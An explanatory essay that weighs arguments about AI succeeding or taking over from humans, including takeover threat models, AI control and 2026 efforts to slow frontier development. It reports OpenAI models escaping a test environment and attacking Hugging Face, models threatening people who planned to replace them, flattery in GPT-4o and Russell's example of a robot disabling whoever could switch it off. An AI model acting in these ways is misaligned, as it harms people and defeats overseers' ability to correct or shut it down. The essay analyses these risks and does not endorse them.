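The users who got GPT-4o back preferred it to a newer model. Writers on AI are more concerned with a successor intelligence, an artificial system that would take over the position humans hold because of their intelligence. Some welcome this, some hope to join the machines, and others want to prevent it. Nearly all appeal to a precedent, usually from nature.

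### Succession as something to welcome

Moravec applied his rule about superior competitors to people. In the passage Joy quotes, he argues that robots in a completely free market would affect humans as northern mammals supposedly affected southern ones. Robotic industries would bid against one another for matter, energy and space, raising prices until humans could not afford to live. Moravec thought governments could delay this, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robots' output and supporting people with the proceeds. He still expected robots to succeed humans, and he approved. In *Robot* he calls them our "mind children" and advises people to give them every advantage, then bow out.

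The South American mammals don't support Moravec's argument, because the dates are evidence against displacement in the group that fits it best. Working horses are a closer precedent for being priced out. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, because tractors and lorries did the same work more cheaply. Unlike horses, people own land and vote, so their fate in the market Moravec describes would depend on whether they kept their property and political power.

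Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, took a similar view in a 1994 article for *Scientific American*. He asked whether robots would inherit the earth and answered, "Yes, but they will be our children." He expected people to replace parts of their brains with artificial ones, so there might be no clear point where humans ended and machines began. He wrote that we owe our minds to all the creatures that lived and died during evolution, and that we should not let that work go to waste.

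Much of this argument depends on the word "children". Parents in nature make sacrifices for offspring that carry their genes, and a machine carries nobody's genes. Minsky and Moravec could reply that knowledge and values matter more than genes. But then the machines would have to inherit human values, which no developer can yet guarantee.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for good results), gave a talk called *AI Succession* in Shanghai in 2023. He urged people to prepare for succession rather than resist it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons for thinking it inevitable: humanity has no single government or shared view of how to run the world, researchers will figure out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent things will gain resources and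 power. He also described a long transition in the universe from things that copy themselves, such as animals, to things that somebody designs.

Sutton's last reason is close to Moravec's rule, with intelligence as the measure of superiority. The best natural test is the replacement of Neanderthals, and nobody has shown that a difference in intelligence decided it. Humans are the obvious case in his favour, but people with brains about the size of ours lived in small, scattered bands for most of the past 300,000 years, so intelligence alone did not bring them much power quickly. His first reason, the lack of a world government, is also weaker than it looks, because biologists had none when they decided against building mirror bacteria.

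Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution (Torres, 2026, *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*). But natural things, such as malaria, can be undesirable, and evolution has no planned next step. According to *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, many early predictions about evolving machines relied on the outdated idea that natural selection drives life toward perfection.

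Daniel Faggella, who runs the AI research firm Emerj, would accept only a "worthy successor", which he defines as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly let it, instead of humanity, determine the future of life. He doubts that the current race between companies will produce one, and he favours international governance to slow it. His precedent is the rise of life from simple sea creatures to humans, which few people would want to have stopped halfway. But new forms of life often appeared without replacing the old ones, and sea snails still exist, so one can be glad that humans evolved without concluding that humans should give up their position.

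### Merging with the machines

In his 2017 post, Altman presented a merge as a way to avoid conflict between humans and AI over which would be dominant. If people did not merge, he wrote, they might be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. A bootloader is a small program that runs only to start a computer. He used "merge" loosely, for anything from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot. He thought the merge had already begun, because phones and social media were steering people's behaviour.

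Altman named no earlier merger, but two natural ones suggest that merging can preserve something of the weaker party without leaving it much influence. The bacteria that became mitochondria can no longer live on their own, and Neanderthals survive only as a small part of the ancestry of people living today.

On 1 May 2026 Altman described OpenAI's aims differently, writing that the company wanted to build tools for people, "not entities to replace them". Torres, a philosopher and critic of the industry, finds this hard to reconcile with Altman's earlier statements, and expects that the rich would never let most people join a merge. In June, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that people would keep the job of deciding what is worth doing. The document lists an automated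 AI researcher as the first of the company's three goals.

A month later, Altman told a podcast that we are now "in the singularity", the supposed moment when machine intelligence overtakes humanity. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group disagreed when interviewed for *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI's models had just escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, but Jackson pointed out that they were still trying to complete a task people had set, and that OpenAI could shut them down. In August, Altman said that people should "deeply control the future", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

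Altman hasn't abandoned the idea of merging people with machines. In January 2026, OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, his brain-interface company, as part of a $250 million funding round. The company hopes to communicate with neurons through molecules and ultrasound, without surgery, according to Infobae's *La startup de Sam Altman que compite con Neuralink recibe millonaria inversión* (2026). When Altman called in November for limits on how intelligent AI could become relative to people, he said the limits could rise as human capabilities grew. Under that rule, enhancing people would also permit more intelligent machines.

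### Warnings from gorillas and babies

Joy saw the future Moravec welcomed as a danger. He worried most about self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a robot or an engineered organism that copies itself can get out of control, and a small group might be able to make one without rare materials or large facilities. He concluded that people should give up some lines of research. The computer designer Danny Hillis, whom Joy consulted, was calmer and expected the changes to come so gradually that people would get used to them. Gradual change may be easier to accept, but that doesn't make it safer, since barred owls have been displacing spotted owls gradually, over decades.

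Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, called his version of the warning the "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019). The human and gorilla lineages separated about ten million years ago, and gorillas now depend on what humans decide. People could end up in the same position with more intelligent machines.

People hunted gorillas and cleared their forests, mostly without any wish to dominate them, which fits Russell's argument that a more capable species can do great harm while pursuing something else. But dependence on people has not always led to decline. Mountain gorillas increased from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than 1,000 because people protected them. Gorillas had no part in designing humans, whereas people do design AI, and Russell's proposed solution relies on that difference. He wants developers to build machines that are uncertain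 about what people want, and that therefore ask, defer and allow people to switch them off.

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton said the only example we have of a less intelligent party controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, suggested giving AI systems something like maternal instincts, so that they would still care about people after becoming more intelligent than them.

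Control of this kind is less rare than Hinton implied. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it changes how an infected dog behaves. But the virus's control over the dog and the baby's control over its mother both evolved over a very long time. A mother has caring instincts because her ancestors' children survived when their parents cared for them. Developers would have to create such instincts deliberately and get them right before the machine became hard to correct. Mothers also have interests of their own. The biologist Robert Trivers showed in 1974 that natural selection favours offspring that demand more than it benefits a parent to give, and mothers in many species abandon young when food is short. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li rejected Hinton's framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

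### Selection among AIs, and the domestication reply

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applies natural selection to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, they must pass on their traits, and some traits must lead to more survival or reproduction than others. AI systems meet all three, because companies build different ones, copy the successful ones and drop the rest. Selection usually produces selfish behaviour, meaning that an organism promotes its own spread at others' expense. Hendrycks therefore expects the most influential AI systems to be selfish too, even if nobody wants that.

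In one of Hendrycks's examples, some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, while others tell them not to get caught. The second kind of agent has more options, so it tends to do better. If one agent in 100 starts out as the second kind, and the ratio of these agents to the law-abiding ones grows by 5% each time companies replace their agents, the two kinds would be equally common after about 94 rounds. Hendrycks points out that AI generations can be extremely short, so this might not take long. If fines and lost customers made the ratio shrink by 5% each time instead, the second kind would slowly disappear, so the outcome depends on what the people and institutions choosing the agents reward.

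Boudry and Friederich base their reply on the fact that Lewontin's conditions can be met whoever or whatever does the selecting. Wolves, shaped by natural selection, and dogs, bred by people, both meet them, but breeders often chose meek and obedient dogs and killed aggressive ones. On the usual definition, an animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard AI is domesticated, since companies decide which models to build, copy and retire.

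Boudry and Friederich argue that competition between companies need not change this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and governments set standards. Nuclear power has also become safer. They acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than either, because it has so many uses and its makers don't understand its inner workings well, but they don't think these problems would turn deliberate selection into the blind kind that favours selfishness. They do agree with Hendrycks that feral AI systems, which would copy themselves without supervision and compete for resources, would be a grave danger.

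The reply works best where customers bear the risk. A passenger has a strong reason to choose a safe airline, but a company that buys an aggressive trading agent may leave the losses to other people. Only rules or liability would make safety profitable there. Boudry and Friederich's airline example already depends partly on such rules.

Deliberate selection can also produce traits that nobody wanted. Breeders chose flat faces in some dogs and got animals that struggle to breathe. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users excessively, and withdrew it within days. The company had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often reward flattery. A model that recognised what its makers were selecting for might hide the unwanted trait. Boudry and Friederich answer that a model with a reason to hide its selfishness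 must already be selfish, so selection has not explained where the selfishness came from. That is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but the risk remains if the selfishness came from somewhere else.

They wrote that GPT-4 was not creating GPT-5 by itself. AI systems now do part of the research on their successors, which gives companies less direct control over the successors' traits, but companies still control reproduction in the sense that matters for domestication.

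### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, questioned why a machine would want control. They argued in a 2019 *Scientific American* article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, that intelligence does not by itself produce a wish to dominate. In their view, humans have this wish because natural selection favoured it in ancestors who lived in groups and competed for status, and machines have no such ancestry. LeCun has since pointed to orangutans, which are highly intelligent but mostly solitary and, he says, have no desire to dominate.

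Animals do differ greatly in how much they fight, and intelligence is a poor predictor of it. Orangutans are an imperfect example, since adult males threaten and sometimes badly injure one another in contests over females.

Russell answered in an online debate that a machine could resist being switched off without any instinct for survival. As he had put it earlier, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Suppose a robot gets 1 point for delivering coffee and none for anything else, and there is a 1% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Its average score is 0.99. Disabling the person at the switch first would raise the average to 1, so a machine that only maximises its points will do that if it can. Computer scientists call this instrumental convergence, because staying on and gaining resources would help with almost any goal. Stephen Omohundro had made the general argument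 in 2008.

LeCun answered that no sensible engineer would give a robot only that goal. In this example, a penalty of more than 0.01 points for disabling the person would prevent it. The disagreement is about whether designers can anticipate every harmful shortcut. They can in a problem with one switch and one cup of coffee, but a system that acts in the wider world has far more ways to reach a goal, and its makers may discover the ones they overlooked only after it has used them. When Hinton proposed giving AI maternal instincts in 2025, LeCun called the idea a simplified version of his own plan to design obedience and empathy into AI systems.

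LeCun and Zador are right that natural selection never acted on language models, but the models learned from enormous amounts of writing by people, whose drives natural selection did shape. They could imitate ambition or a fear of death without having evolved either. The tests in which models threatened people who planned to replace them are consistent with both this explanation and Russell's.

### Losing control without a contest

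Humans might lose control to machines without deliberately handing it over and without the machines seizing it. The passage that alarmed Joy most, which he found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, describes people letting machines make more decisions because the machines make better ones. Society eventually becomes so complicated that people can't make those decisions well themselves, and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". Joy learned only when he turned the page that the writer was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy condemned the crimes but found some merit in the argument.

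Jan Kulveit of Charles University in Prague and his colleagues developed this idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of this work, the institutions would have less reason to serve human interests. Losing influence over one institution could also speed up the loss of influence over others. For example, companies that no longer needed workers could lobby for laws that favored automation, and citizens with less economic power would find it harder to object.

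Their best precedent comes from politics. Governments funded by oil depend less on taxes, and many political scientists think this makes them less responsive to their citizens, though others dispute how strong the effect is. Norway stayed democratic after it became rich from oil, probably because its democratic institutions were already solid when it found the oil. This suggests that a society could keep its institutions working for people even if it no longer needed their labour, as long as it secured those institutions early enough.

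People can depend on a system without losing control to it. Cities would collapse without electricity, but the grid doesn't decide how people should live. The danger that Kaczynski and Kulveit describe arises when people depend on a system that also makes decisions for them, and they can no longer judge those decisions. Hendrycks predicts that competition would push companies in this direction, because those that insisted on checking every decision would fall behind. This kind of handover wouldn't require selfish AI systems, so Boudry and Friederich's argument would not rule it out even if they were right about domestication.

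### Why "it has never happened" proves little

A common reassurance is that no species has ever built its own successor, so humans probably won't either. There is a standard formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published in the eighteenth century. Mathematicians call it the rule of succession, though it has nothing to do with species. After n cases without the event, the chance that it happens in the next case is

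1/(n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession starts by treating every chance from 0 to 100% as equally likely. This is equivalent to adding two imaginary cases to the record, one in which the event happened and one in which it didn't. Ten cases without a successor therefore give a 1/12 chance, or about 8%, that the next case will have one, and a thousand give 1/1,002, or about 0.1%.

Nobody can say which number of cases is right, because any event belongs to many classes and the estimate depends on which one we choose. Statisticians call this the reference-class problem.

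| What counts as a comparable case | Cases so far | Chance for humans |
|---|---|---|
| A species that tried to build something more intelligent than itself | 0 | 50% |
| Another species of human | about 10 | 8% |
| Another living species of mammal | about 6,500 | 0.015% |

The top row uses the most relevant class, but that class has no cases, so the formula only returns its starting assumption. The bottom row has plenty of cases, but almost all of them are irrelevant. For example, the fact that mice have never built computers is not evidence about people who are trying to. The rule also wrongly assumes that the chance is the same in every case.

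The record is also biased, because people can't look back on a time when something replaced humanity. Every living species has so far avoided extinction, and that would still be true of a species the day before it died out.

Above all, the formula can't be used to estimate what would happen if someone did build a successor intelligence, because it relies on counting species that never built one. The chance that a successor replaces humans is the chance that people build it multiplied by the chance that it then takes over. If the chance of building it is 50%, a 10% chance of takeover gives 5% overall, and a 90% chance gives 45%.

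People who expect a takeover have the same difficulty choosing a reference class. Introduced plants in New Zealand are known to have driven only about one native species in 700 extinct. Most large mammals in the Americas died out around the time people arrived, although climate may have contributed. Counting past cases can't show whether a machine is more like a new plant or a new hunter, because that depends on whether it would need the same resources as people, what it would pursue, and whether people could stop it.

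### Can the makers hold back?

In 2017, Altman wrote that the development leading to a merge "probably cannot be stopped". *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July by employees of leading AI companies, provides some evidence on whether developers can at least slow it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. One copy lists 1,171 signatories, including Pachocki of OpenAI and John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines. The signatories warned that automating AI research could lead to systems people can't understand or control, and that competition puts each company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

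*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of the four largest AI developers followed, endorsing a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. After Amodei called for it, Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* refers back to this exchange.

OpenAI and Anthropic also changed what they were doing. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost". On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next leading model from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on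 superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to work such as safety and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if security had not improved enough by January.

These steps are real but small. Six weeks is a short time, and Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's smaller research projects, which continued, would make up some of the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new leading model to improve later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Landymore finds it absurd that Altman, who heads one of the largest AI companies, complains about the speed of AI as if someone else were responsible. Both companies also have business reasons to sound careful. Anthropic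 raised $81.3 billion in its first public share sale eleven days before Amodei's announcement.

Neither company has renounced building a successor intelligence. OpenAI said that it "would rather never build superintelligence" than lose human control of the future, but it still considers it imperative to build smarter AI. It wants developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. It suggests basing these thresholds on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Perplexity could help to compare models, but it is an awkward way to limit them relative to people. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and his colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models predicted the next word better than people did.

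Amodei argues that voluntary steps will not be enough and that only a law can make every company comply. He has proposed five principles for such a law, covering risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside each company, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. Mowshowitz (2026) goes through them in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

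The usual political objection to slowing AI development is that China would take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. If American companies held each new model back for another six months, Chinese companies would also wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. Limiting American companies' computing power would shrink the lead, but by less than one might expect. If each step forward needs ten times as much computing power as the last, a company that gives up half its computing power loses only about a third of a step. These are estimates about an untested policy, and China might respond to an American slowdown by investing more.

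The US government had opposed putting safety first well before these calls. Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws on AI. In 2026, his administration settled on a voluntary accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates for the accord's milestones, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by the end of January 2027. None of the milestones limits how fast a company may build its next model.
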